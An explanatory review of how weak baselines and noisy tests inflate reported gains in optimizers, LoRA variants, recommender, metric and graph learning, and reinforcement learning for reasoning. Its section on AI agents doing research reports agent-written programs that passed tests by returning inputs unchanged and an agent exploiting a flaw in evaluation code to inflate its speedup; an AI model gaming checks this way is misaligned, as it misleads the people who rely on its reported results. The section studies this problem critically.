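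A lower pretraining loss may also not lead to a better model after fine-tuning, the further training on a narrower task that developers usually do before releasing a language model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining text, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. AdamW's advantage appeared at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters in larger models.

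Their explanation treats fine-tuning as a disturbance to the scores the model gives each possible next word. A correct answer survives the disturbance more easily if its score is far above the others, relative to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. Muon did better on this measure after pretraining on a little text, and AdamW did better after pretraining on a lot. Li and colleagues proved a related result for one update of a simple linear model and found the same trend in longer simulations. These results make the explanation plausible for language models but don't establish it.

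### A competition with fixed rules

The strongest evidence that better optimizers exist comes from a competition that removed many of the usual ways to favour a new method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, because the field had no convincing standard way to compare training algorithms. Each entry must train several networks to a target score on identical hardware, for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and image classification. The benchmark measures elapsed time, so slow steps count against an optimizer.

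*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, for 18 entries from 10 teams. Entrants could choose between two sets of rules. Under the external tuning rules, they supplied one range of hyperparameters for all tasks. The organizers drew five settings from it and counted the fastest successful run. They repeated this five times and took the median. Under the self-tuning rules, each entry got one run per attempt, and tuning time counted as training time. The organizers also tested entries on modified versions of some tasks, to discourage entrants from fitting their methods to the known tasks.

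Distributed Shampoo won under the external tuning rules. It cut training time by about 28% on average compared with a tuned NAdamW baseline, a speedup of about 1.4x. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules, cutting training time by about 8% compared with a separate baseline that also used no tuning.

The averages depend partly on how the organizers scored failures. Both Shampoo and the baseline failed to reach the target reliably on one of the eight main tasks, and the organizers scored each as if it had succeeded just after the time limit. Shampoo won because it was reliable across the whole set, although it was fastest on only two tasks and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation.

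Even under the competition's shared rules, speeds in the two permitted software libraries could differ by up to 60%, more than the winning margin, until Kasimbeg and colleagues adopted newer features of PyTorch. The competition confirms that matrix-based methods can save real time, but because its tasks did not include training a language model, it does not show that they save as much in training large ones.

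### Less tuning as an improvement

Critics of inflated speedups assume that someone will tune the baseline properly. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that comparisons should include the tuning effort. An optimizer that does well at almost any setting may be more useful than one that does slightly better, but only at a setting that takes 100 trials to find. They define an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, and measure its expected best result after a given number of random trials, using the method of Dodge and colleagues.

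Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice at every budget. On the classification tasks, tuning Adam's other hyperparameters as well gave worse average results until the budget reached about 16 trials, because extra settings make a good combination harder to find when there are few trials. The argument about inclusion assumes unlimited tuning, so this result doesn't contradict it. The budget leaves out an earlier search, on mostly the same tasks, that Sivaprasad and colleagues used to obtain their hyperparameter distributions.

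Schedule-Free AdamW is an improvement of this kind. On the seven main tasks that both methods completed, it took about 10% less time than the external tuning baseline. It used one machine, while the baseline needed five to try its settings in parallel.

By this standard, the result for Muon depends on what the user already knows. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. But AdamW did better on language when the two were compared by elapsed time, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in the implementation tested. With only one randomly chosen setting, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. Someone starting without a known recipe may therefore be better off with AdamW. A developer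 who has already tuned Muon on small models may find Muon easier to scale up, since Wen and colleagues needed to retune only its learning rate.

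## LoRA variants: ten fine-tuning methods and one learning rate

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widely used way to fine-tune a language model by training only a small addition to each weight matrix. Researchers have published dozens of variants and reported large improvements. In early 2026, three re-evaluations found that most of the gains they tested disappear when the original LoRA is trained with a suitable learning rate or batch size. Undertuned baselines had also inflated the reported speedups of new pretraining optimizers.

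### How LoRA works

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, partly because AdamW stores two running averages for each weight it trains. Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021) to freeze each pretrained matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x, the layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is small, and α sets the strength of the addition. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, developers can add the scaled product to W, so the model runs as fast as the original.

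A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

Splitting the update into two factors also changes what the learning rate means. Take a single weight w = w₀ + ba, with α = r, and let g be the gradient dL/dw. By the chain rule, the gradient is ag for b and bg for a. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes w by approximately

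−η · (a² + b²) · g

The effective learning rate is η(a² + b²), so it depends on the size of the entries in the adapter matrices B and A. Two methods that start with different values of a and b take steps of different sizes at the same nominal learning rate.

### Three ways to change it

PiSSA changes the starting point. Fanxu Meng, Zhaohui Wang and Muhan Zhang proposed in *PiSSA* (2024) to start the adapter from the largest singular values of W and freeze only the remainder. Take

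W = [3 0; 0 1]

with r = 1. PiSSA sets B to the column (√3, 0) and A to the row (√3, 0), so BA = [3 0; 0 0], and freezes [0 0; 0 1]. The sum is still W, but the adapter now has large entries from the start. MiLoRA, another variant, does the reverse. It puts the smallest singular values in the adapter, in order to protect what the model already knows.

DoRA changes the form of the model by treating each column of the weight matrix as a direction and a length. It uses B and A to change the direction, and trains the length as a separate number. If the adapter turns a column (3, 4) into (4, 3), the direction changes, but turning it into (6, 8) has no effect, because DoRA divides by the column's length before multiplying by the trained length.

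LoFT changes the optimizer. In the example with a single weight, ordinary fine-tuning moves w by −ηg, while a LoRA step on b alone moves it by −ηa²g. LoFT divides the gradient for b by a² to cancel the extra factor, and it updates b and a in turn. With full matrices, the same correction produces the part of an ordinary fine-tuning step that the adapter can express. LoFT also corrects AdamW's running averages to match.

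According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the papers introducing these methods reported large gains. The PiSSA paper reported about 10% higher accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The DoRA paper reported a 37.2% gain on commonsense reasoning, and the LoFT paper reported a further 40.0% gain over DoRA in the same setting.

### An audit of 64 papers

Lee and colleagues checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants tuned their baseline, the original LoRA. Major conferences and journals had published 54 of the papers, and the rest were highly cited or recent preprints. 46 papers kept LoRA's learning rate fixed, and only one varied all three main hyperparameters: learning rate, batch size and rank.

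The criteria were strict. A paper counted as tuning LoRA's learning rate only if it tried at least three values, so the 46 that failed include the paper on LoRA-GA, which tried two. Lee and colleagues also didn't count tuning on models that don't generate text, such as RoBERTa. Even so, many of the papers that passed reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered the best setting for every method.

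### Ten methods, each at its own learning rate

Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with nine variants on models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, commonsense reasoning, coding and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over a range wide enough to include each method's best.

On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the best accuracies of all ten methods fell within 0.84 percentage points of one another. LoRA peaked at 49.60% with a learning rate of 0.0002, and PiSSA peaked at 49.43% with a tenth of that, 0.00002. In the main comparisons on larger models, which covered LoRA and four variants, the best and worst methods differed by 0.43 to 1.81 points.

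The table shows how much a fixed learning rate can distort the result. It gives Llama-2-7B's average accuracy, in percent, on two mathematics tests at rank 128 and a batch size of 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 22.69 | 29.84 |
| 0.00011 | 30.74 | 34.45 |
| 0.0002 | 32.62 | 35.31 |
| 0.00063 | 35.66 | 31.59 |
| 0.0011 | 0.00 | 27.83 |

A comparison at only the lowest learning rate would show PiSSA seven points ahead of LoRA, while one at only 0.00063 would show it four points behind. With each method at its best rate, LoRA leads by 0.35 points, which is effectively a tie because these are single runs.

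A fixed learning rate can also hide the benefit of a higher rank. For LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, the best learning rate was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy rose with rank when they retuned the learning rate for each rank. They think this partly explains why many earlier papers saw no consistent improvement from higher ranks.

### The curvature explanation

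Why do the best learning rates differ so much? Lee and colleagues explain this through the curvature of the loss, which is easiest to see with one weight. Let the loss be ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step of gradient descent gives

w_new = (1 − ηh) · w

After n steps, the loss is (1 − ηh)²ⁿ times its starting value. A learning rate of 1/h reaches the minimum in one step, while any rate above 2/h makes the loss grow.

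Suppose method P has curvature h = 1, method Q has h = 10, and both start with a loss of 1. They are equally good, since P reaches zero in one step at a learning rate of 1, and Q does so at 0.1. After ten steps at a shared rate of 0.02, P has a loss of 0.67 and Q has a loss of 0.01. After ten steps at a shared rate of 0.25, P's loss falls to 0.003 and Q's rises to about 3,300. P and Q could be the same method written in different variables, since rescaling a weight changes the curvature.

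With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, where large steps overshoot first, so the best learning rate should fall as this eigenvalue rises. The adapter's starting values affect this eigenvalue. In the example w = w₀ + ba, if the loss has curvature c in w, its largest curvature in a and b is c(a² + b²) wherever the gradient is zero. The factor a² + b² also multiplies the learning rate, so larger starting entries require a lower nominal rate.

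Lee and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue at the start of training, layer by layer, for LoRA and the five variants that change the starting point. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, relative to LoRA, were:

| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] (random numbers in both A and B) | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
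| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |

The trend supports the explanation, but the numbers are far from proportional. The simple quadratic also cannot explain one result in the table for Llama-2-7B. PiSSA has the higher curvature, so it should fail first as the learning rate rises, yet at 0.0011 it still worked while LoRA had collapsed. Curvature at the first step is probably more useful for choosing where to begin a learning-rate search than for predicting how training will end. It is also little help with DoRA and LoFT, which can start with the same curvature as LoRA. Lee and colleagues left such variants for future work.

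### Two other re-evaluations

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, January 2026) reached much the same conclusion with more variants and a different model. It tested 20 variants, using eight learning rates to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code. At the lowest rate, 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and LoRA 52.82%. At the best rates, the top variant scored 75.59% and LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one question out of 1,319. On code, only two variants beat LoRA, both marginally.

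He and colleagues attribute the early lead to larger gradients. Because B starts at zero, A receives no gradient at first and LoRA moves slowly. LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger, which helps when the learning rate is too low or training is too short. This fits the curvature account, since larger adapter entries produce both larger gradients and higher curvature.

Their main results come from one random seed per setting, which isn't enough to rank methods that score almost the same. But some of the researchers had invented variants, including GoRA and RaLoRA, and had no obvious reason to favour the original. They also found that DoRA needed 75% more memory than LoRA in their standard set-up, and that the slowest variant took almost eight times as long to train. If accuracy is equal, the extra memory and training time count against the variants.

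*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines why PiSSA, which trains the largest components of W, and MiLoRA, which trains the smallest, had both been reported to improve on LoRA on what seemed to be the same benchmarks. Lee and Lee fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with nine batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate at each. PiSSA did better than MiLoRA with large batches and worse with small ones, and the original PiSSA experiments had used larger batches than the MiLoRA experiments. LoRA at its own best batch size beat both.

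With a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer updates. One pass through 100,000 examples takes 6,250 updates with batches of 16 and about 195 with batches of 512. A method that learns quickly at the start, as PiSSA does, should therefore have an advantage with large batches.

The two teams disagree about which hyperparameter matters more. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B never exceeded 16.1% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.00002 with any of three batch sizes, but reached about 20.6% with each of them once they tuned the learning rate. Lee and Lee reply that the other team tried too few batch sizes, and that a better learning rate cannot make up for a bad batch size. Both are partly right, because in an additional experiment by Lee and colleagues, tuning the learning rate compensated for batch sizes up to 128, but from 256 upwards the best accuracy fell for both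 LoRA and PiSSA.

Lee and Lee also doubt that curvature at the start of training can guide tuning, because it changes as training goes on and because the usual rules for gradient descent don't reliably carry over to Adam. They recommend tuning the batch size on the full dataset but with a smaller model and a lower rank, since the best batch size depended mostly on the amount of data.

### Small advantages and untested cases

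Some variants may still have small advantages at particular ranks. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or less, but led by 0.33 points at rank 256. DoRA's largest lead over LoRA was 1.1 points, at rank 8. Scores in this set-up often had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points across three runs, so PiSSA's lead could easily be chance, while DoRA's might be real. In the main comparison on code with Llama-2-7B, LoRA came last of the five methods, 1.75 points behind Init[AB], although each result was again from a single run.

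A variant could also be useful because it is easier to tune. On Gemma-3-1B at rank 128, Lee and colleagues marked every setting that reached at least 18.5% accuracy, about 90% of the maximum. PiSSA reached that threshold at three or four of the 12 learning rates, depending on the batch size, and LoRA at two or three. This is a slight advantage at most, and it only helps someone who knows that PiSSA works best at lower learning rates than LoRA.

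The evidence for all ten methods comes from the two smallest models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, and no model in these studies had more than 13 billion. Lee and colleagues also kept some settings fixed, such as the learning rate schedule and which layers receive adapters. They took these mainly from PiSSA's recipe, which might favour PiSSA over variants developed with other settings.

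Lee and colleagues name one variant that may be a real exception, LoRA-One, but they did not test it. It starts the adapter from the gradient of the full weight matrix, and the LoRA-One paper reported an advantage of about 2% on Llama even after a thorough search over learning rates. Lee and colleagues also did not measure how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, which MiLoRA is designed to reduce, so a tie on the new task does not rule out that benefit.

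## Recommender systems, metric learning and graph learning: audits of whole fields

The LoRA re-evaluations compared variants of a single technique, but audits of whole fields have found similar problems among more varied methods. In recommender systems and metric learning, many new methods were little or no better than older ones. In graph learning, two thirds of papers included a result significantly worse than one already on record for the same method. AI agents now do some methods research, and weak baselines can inflate their results too.

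### Recommender systems: seven papers out of eighteen

A recommender system uses records of what people watched, bought or rated to suggest other items. Researchers usually test one by hiding some of each user's items and checking whether the system ranks them near the top of its list. By 2019, deep learning dominated this research.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 long papers that proposed a deep learning method for producing lists of recommendations. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available, with enough information to recreate the split into training and test data. When something was missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days for a reply. Only 7 of the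 18 met these conditions.

They reran the seven methods on the original data, using the hyperparameters that the inventors had reported as best. They then added simple competitors: a single list of the most popular items for all users, several nearest-neighbour methods, and two methods based on random walks between users and items. An automated search tried 35 settings for each competitor that needed tuning.

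Item-based nearest neighbours recommends items similar to those the user already has. If n_i people used item i, n_j used item j and n_ij used both, the similarity is

s = n_ij / (√(n_i · n_j) + h)

where h, the shrinkage, is a hyperparameter that reduces similarities based on few people. Suppose Ann has watched films A and B. Nine people watched A, nine watched C, and six watched both. Only Ann and Bob watched B, only Bob watched D, and Bob has seen neither A nor C. Without shrinkage, D's similarity to B is 1/√2 = 0.71 and C's similarity to A is 6/9 = 0.67, so the method recommends D to Ann on the strength of one other viewer. With h = 10, the similarities are 0.09 and 0.32, and it recommends C.

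Some of the original comparisons left out the shrinkage setting. The paper on Collaborative Memory Networks used nearest neighbours without it, and the paper on neural collaborative filtering varied only the number of neighbours.

Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one simple competitor. On the Epinions dataset, Collaborative Memory Networks beat nearest neighbours, but the popularity list beat both, placing the hidden item in the top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural method. On the data split its inventors published, SpectralCF found 50% more of the hidden items than the best simple method. The test half of that split contained far more popular items than it would in a random split. On fresh random splits, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the hidden items in its top 20, slightly fewer than the popularity list, while nearest neighbours found 28%.

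The exception was Mult-VAE, which beat every simple method by 10 to 20%, but its lead over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was at most 5%. On Netflix data, that lead disappeared on the measure the auditors had tuned SLIM for.

The auditors tuned the simple methods themselves but did not retune the neural ones. This was less unequal than it looks, because the inventors of the neural methods had already tuned them on the same data, though a new search might have improved some of them.

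### The authors' replies and a larger audit

Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the audit to 26 papers from six conferences and could reproduce 12. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours beat the proposed methods in 8 of the 12. After the team added established linear and matrix methods to the comparison, only Mult-VAE was still clearly better than the baselines, and on only one dataset.

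The team got no reply about 10 of the 14 papers it could not reproduce. Researchers behind two other methods sent code that they had not published. NeuRec's developers tried to help explain why their public code did not produce their published results, but nobody found the reason. SpectralCF's developers did not explain their unusual data split. The lack of a reply doesn't show that a result was wrong, since preparing code for strangers takes time and brings little credit.

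Some methods had improved on a weak baseline. CVAE, for example, always beat its predecessor CDL, but simple methods beat both on three of four datasets. Neural collaborative filtering became the standard baseline for later neural methods, so those methods could report progress without matching older techniques. It was also slow to tune. One training run on a popular film-ratings dataset took four hours, while a newer linear method reached better accuracy in about 12 seconds.

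### Matrix factorization, tuned by people who knew it

Matrix factorization gives every user a vector p and every item a vector q, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) aimed to improve on this by replacing the dot product with a small neural network, which was expected to learn more complex relationships. Its best model, NeuMF, combined the network with a weighted dot product.

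In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues tuned plain matrix factorization on the same two datasets. In the test, a method ranks one hidden item per user among 100 random ones, and the table shows how often the hidden item ranked in the top ten. All rows except the last come from the audit by Ferrari Dacrema's team.

| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
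|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.4% | 27.4% |
| SLIM | 71.6% | 86.8% |
| Matrix factorization, earlier version | 71.1% | 87.6% |
| NeuMF | 70.9% | 87.8% |
| Matrix factorization, retuned | 72.9% | 89.0% |

The weighted dot product in NeuMF is partly a reparameterization. It computes the sum of w·p·q over all the entries of the two vectors, with a learned weight w for each entry. Since training could learn the product w·p directly as p, the weights add nothing to what the model can express. But they undermine regularization, which here means a penalty on the squared size of the vectors. For single-entry vectors with p = 2, q = 3 and w = 1, the product is 6 and the penalty is proportional to 4 + 9 = 13. With p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and w = 100, the product is still 6, but the penalty is 100 times smaller. Unless the penalty also covers w, it no longer constrains the model. Rendle and colleagues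 suggest this and poor tuning as the two reasons why the weighted version had scored much worse than their plain dot product.

The neural version can do worse than a dot product, even though a large enough network can approximate one. In a separate experiment with artificial data, a network needed many parameters and a lot of training data to learn a dot product accurately. Rendle's team accept that better tuning might also improve NeuMF. Their result removes the evidence that the network was better, but doesn't prove that it could never be better.

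An earlier study, *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019), showed that published results can greatly understate how well an established method performs. It examined five years of papers on predicting film ratings in the MovieLens 10M dataset. Those papers reported steady progress, with the lowest error reaching 0.7634. For Bayesian matrix factorization, an older method, they reported an error of 0.8197. When Rendle, Zhang and Koren reran that method carefully, its error was 0.7633. Adding techniques that researchers had known for almost a decade, such as accounting for when people rated a film, lowered it to 0.7485.

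Statistical tests would not have revealed the problem. One of the papers reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, while a better set-up lowered the error by 0.056. A significance test measures how much results vary within one set-up, so it can't detect a set-up that is consistently bad.

The same study contrasts these papers with the Netflix Prize, a competition that ended in 2009. Entrants benefited from any improvement, including running an old method better. Published errors for plain matrix factorization fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same test data, in a competition where a difference of 0.01 counted as large. Academic authors have less reason to spend months on an old method, because journals and conferences rarely treat a better baseline as a contribution.

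RecSys, the field's main conference, introduced a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed the 51 papers the track accepted up to 2025. They concluded that this work had improved transparency and documentation but relied on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and test protocols. A more basic objection applies even when every method is perfectly tuned. In *Methodological Issues in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2020) point out that most of these experiments never show a recommendation to a user, and that better accuracy on old records does not necessarily make recommendations more useful.

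### Metric learning: different networks, same losses

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into vectors so that images of the same class, such as one species of bird, end up close together. Much of the research proposes new loss functions. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim examined the field in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020).

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" found that metric learning papers often changed more than the loss function. One 2017 paper used a ResNet50 network and reported a large gain over methods that used GoogleNet. According to Analytics India Magazine, GoogleNet starts from much lower accuracy, so much of the gain probably came from the network. Other papers changed the number of dimensions in their embeddings. Authors also apparently chose hyperparameters by their scores on the test data.

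The usual accuracy measures had weaknesses too. Recall at 1, for example, measures only how often an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Suppose ten pictures of one bird species form five tight pairs, scattered among pictures of other species. Each picture's nearest neighbour is the other member of its pair, so recall at 1 is 100% for these pictures, although the network has not grouped the species together.

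Musgrave's team retested many losses with one type of network and one optimizer, choosing hyperparameters by cross-validation on held-out parts of the training data. They used three standard datasets, of birds, cars and products. DeepLearning.AI's *misleading metrics* reports that, under these conditions, metric learning had not improved since 2006. The blog series *Quick Notes* describes the newest losses as marginally better than the classic ones. Both descriptions concern only the losses, because the audit deliberately held the network constant. Image search could still have improved a great deal over the same period because networks got better.

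### Graph learning: a leaderboard built from 885 papers

Graph learning makes predictions about networks of connected things, such as atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. Most of its methods are graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours.

Rerunning every method in a field takes a lot of work, so *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) compares published numbers instead. Its software starts from a few well-known papers and follows citations in both directions. A language model screens titles and abstracts for relevance, and a second model finds the results tables in each paper's source files, matches them to datasets and copies out the scores. By 15 October 2026, the leaderboard held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. On ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand,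 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the software had missed about a third of the results it should have found.

In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper. Outdated or weak results are therefore common, but they do not necessarily make a paper's conclusion wrong.

One reason is that a paper counts if even one of its results is weak, and the average paper contributed 31 results. If those 31 comparisons were independent, an error rate of 3.5% per result would put about 67% of papers in this group. Of the individual results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% had a significantly better earlier value.

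The test also sets a low bar for counting a score as significantly worse. It compares each score with earlier scores for the same method and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a lucky earlier run can make an equally good later one look weak. When neither paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. Methods that share a name may also differ in details, such as whether they include skip connections. But the software missed many results, so some weak baselines probably went undetected.

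The size of the gaps is better evidence of harm. In 38.5% of the cases, replacing the reported score with the best recorded score closed at least half the distance to the top result on that dataset. On one benchmark, where models predict the properties of protein fragments called peptides, a simple graph network now ranks first. The paper that introduced the benchmark had reported a much weaker score for that network, which made newer transformer methods look better than they were.

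On some datasets, the graph may add little. Ritzert compared each paper's methods with a plain neural network that uses each node's features but ignores the connections between nodes. On Cornell, a small dataset, the plain network's best recorded score beat every other method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. This comparison favours the plain network, because its best score from many runs is compared with the results of one paper at a time. Still, a dataset on which the plain network does so well is a poor test of whether a method makes good use of connections. Cornell and similar datasets appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five groups of benchmarks Ritzert tracked.

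### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now repeatedly propose a change, test it and keep it if the score improves. This makes tuning easy, but the measured gain still depends on the baseline. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) reports a four-day pilot in which language models tried to speed up software for running other language models. The best version of one small program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from, which was already 5.2 times as fast as the draft.

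Two other programs seemed to run 61,000 times faster than their baselines. They were supposed to compute functions such as max(0, z), but they returned their input unchanged. The answers were correct only because all the test inputs happened to be positive. Chen also cites the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent from Sakana AI. Its reported speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when results in which it had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code were excluded.

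These numbers come from a single pilot. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, using a system that turns research papers from 18 fields into tasks that a program can score. One agent builds the task and a simple starting solution, and another reimplements the paper's method as a baseline. Four language models then worked on 120 tasks, in three sessions of up to an hour each, without seeing the paper or the baseline. At least one model beat the baseline on 68 of the tasks.

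A language model read the session records and labeled 95% of the successful sessions as including work beyond hyperparameter tuning. That figure overstates how much the agents invented, because such work included repairing a program that would not run and evaluating alternatives. No human checked the labels. Tuning also appeared in 34% of successful sessions by Claude Opus 5 and 77% of those by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Some agents did change the method, including one that averaged over the possible values of parameters that the baseline had fixed at a single estimate.

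The baselines that the agents beat were also weaker. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and an ideal target scores 1, the median baseline scored 0.46 in the tasks where an agent won and 0.76 in the others. Either poor reimplementations or methods with more room for improvement would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues adapted the tasks to small computing budgets and caution that beating a reproduced baseline does not establish an advance on the original problem.

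The agents also kept many changes that may not have been improvements. In sessions with usable logs, 44% of the gains accepted by Claude Opus 5 and 73% of those accepted by Claude Haiku 4.5 were smaller than the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in a score.

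## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: gains within the error of the test

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In 2025 many papers reported that this greatly improved the mathematical reasoning of language models. Re-evaluations that year found that many of the gains were within the tests' margin of error or came from underestimating the starting model. As in the audits of recommender systems, a few held up.

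### Learning from checkable answers

To train a model this way, researchers use problems with known solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest method, REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log π

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A, the advantage, measures how much better the reward was than expected. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

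Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

GRPO takes the rest of its method from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017 and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Both methods can make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from moving too far from the version that wrote them, they maximize

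min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good answer started at a probability of 0.5, the objective stops increasing once the probability passes 0.6.

### Seeds and hidden extras

Reinforcement learning had evaluation problems long before researchers applied it to reasoning. Peter Henderson and colleagues examined them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson's group ran one algorithm ten times with the same hyperparameters but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages could look as if they came from different algorithms. None of the papers Henderson's group reviewed had used more than five seeds.

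PPO owed much of its reputation to an unequal comparison. Its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), explicitly limits how much the model's behaviour changes at each step. PPO scored higher, and researchers credited its clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled rewards and inputs, started from different weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training.

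They then added these extras to TRPO and removed them from PPO. Each number in the table is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents on one of three simulated walking and hopping tasks.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

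On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 in the usual comparison, where PPO has the extras and TRPO doesn't. The lead falls to 47 when both have the extras and to 99 when neither does. On Humanoid, TRPO with extras beat PPO by 224. That result may overstate TRPO's advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO.

PPO without clipping, but with a tuned set of extras, did slightly better than standard PPO on Humanoid and worse on the other two tasks. Clipping also can't guarantee that ρ stays within the limit. At the first update ρ is 1 for every action, so clipping has no effect, and a large step can push ρ past the limit. PPO is still simpler than TRPO and needs less computation, and these advantages don't depend on the extras.

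*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) extended this kind of test to more than 250,000 experiments. It found that the distribution of an agent's actions before training had a surprisingly large effect on performance.

### The error of a 30-question test

Papers on mathematical reasoning often report scores on AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 questions a year. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, the standard error of its score is

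√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 18 points in either direction.

Suppose a new method raises the true accuracy from 50% to 53%. If each model answers its own set of n questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / n). For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold, the gain must be 2.8 times this standard error, so

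n = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,400

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions on which their results differ affect the comparison. If they differ on a fifth of the questions, about 1,700 questions are enough, which is still as many as AIME produces in 58 years.

Running a model repeatedly on the same 30 questions removes only part of the error. One small model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that accuracy, the full standard error for one run is 8.3 points. The choice of questions accounts for the rest, about 6.7 points (the two parts combine as squares). Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run error from 4.8 to 1.5 points but leaves the error from the choice of questions unchanged, although comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of it.

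### When another model gives the score

Tests whose questions have no single right answer have another source of noise. Researchers often use a language model to score the responses, and these models differ in which systems they score higher. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured these differences with 350,000 judgments of responses to four sets of questions.

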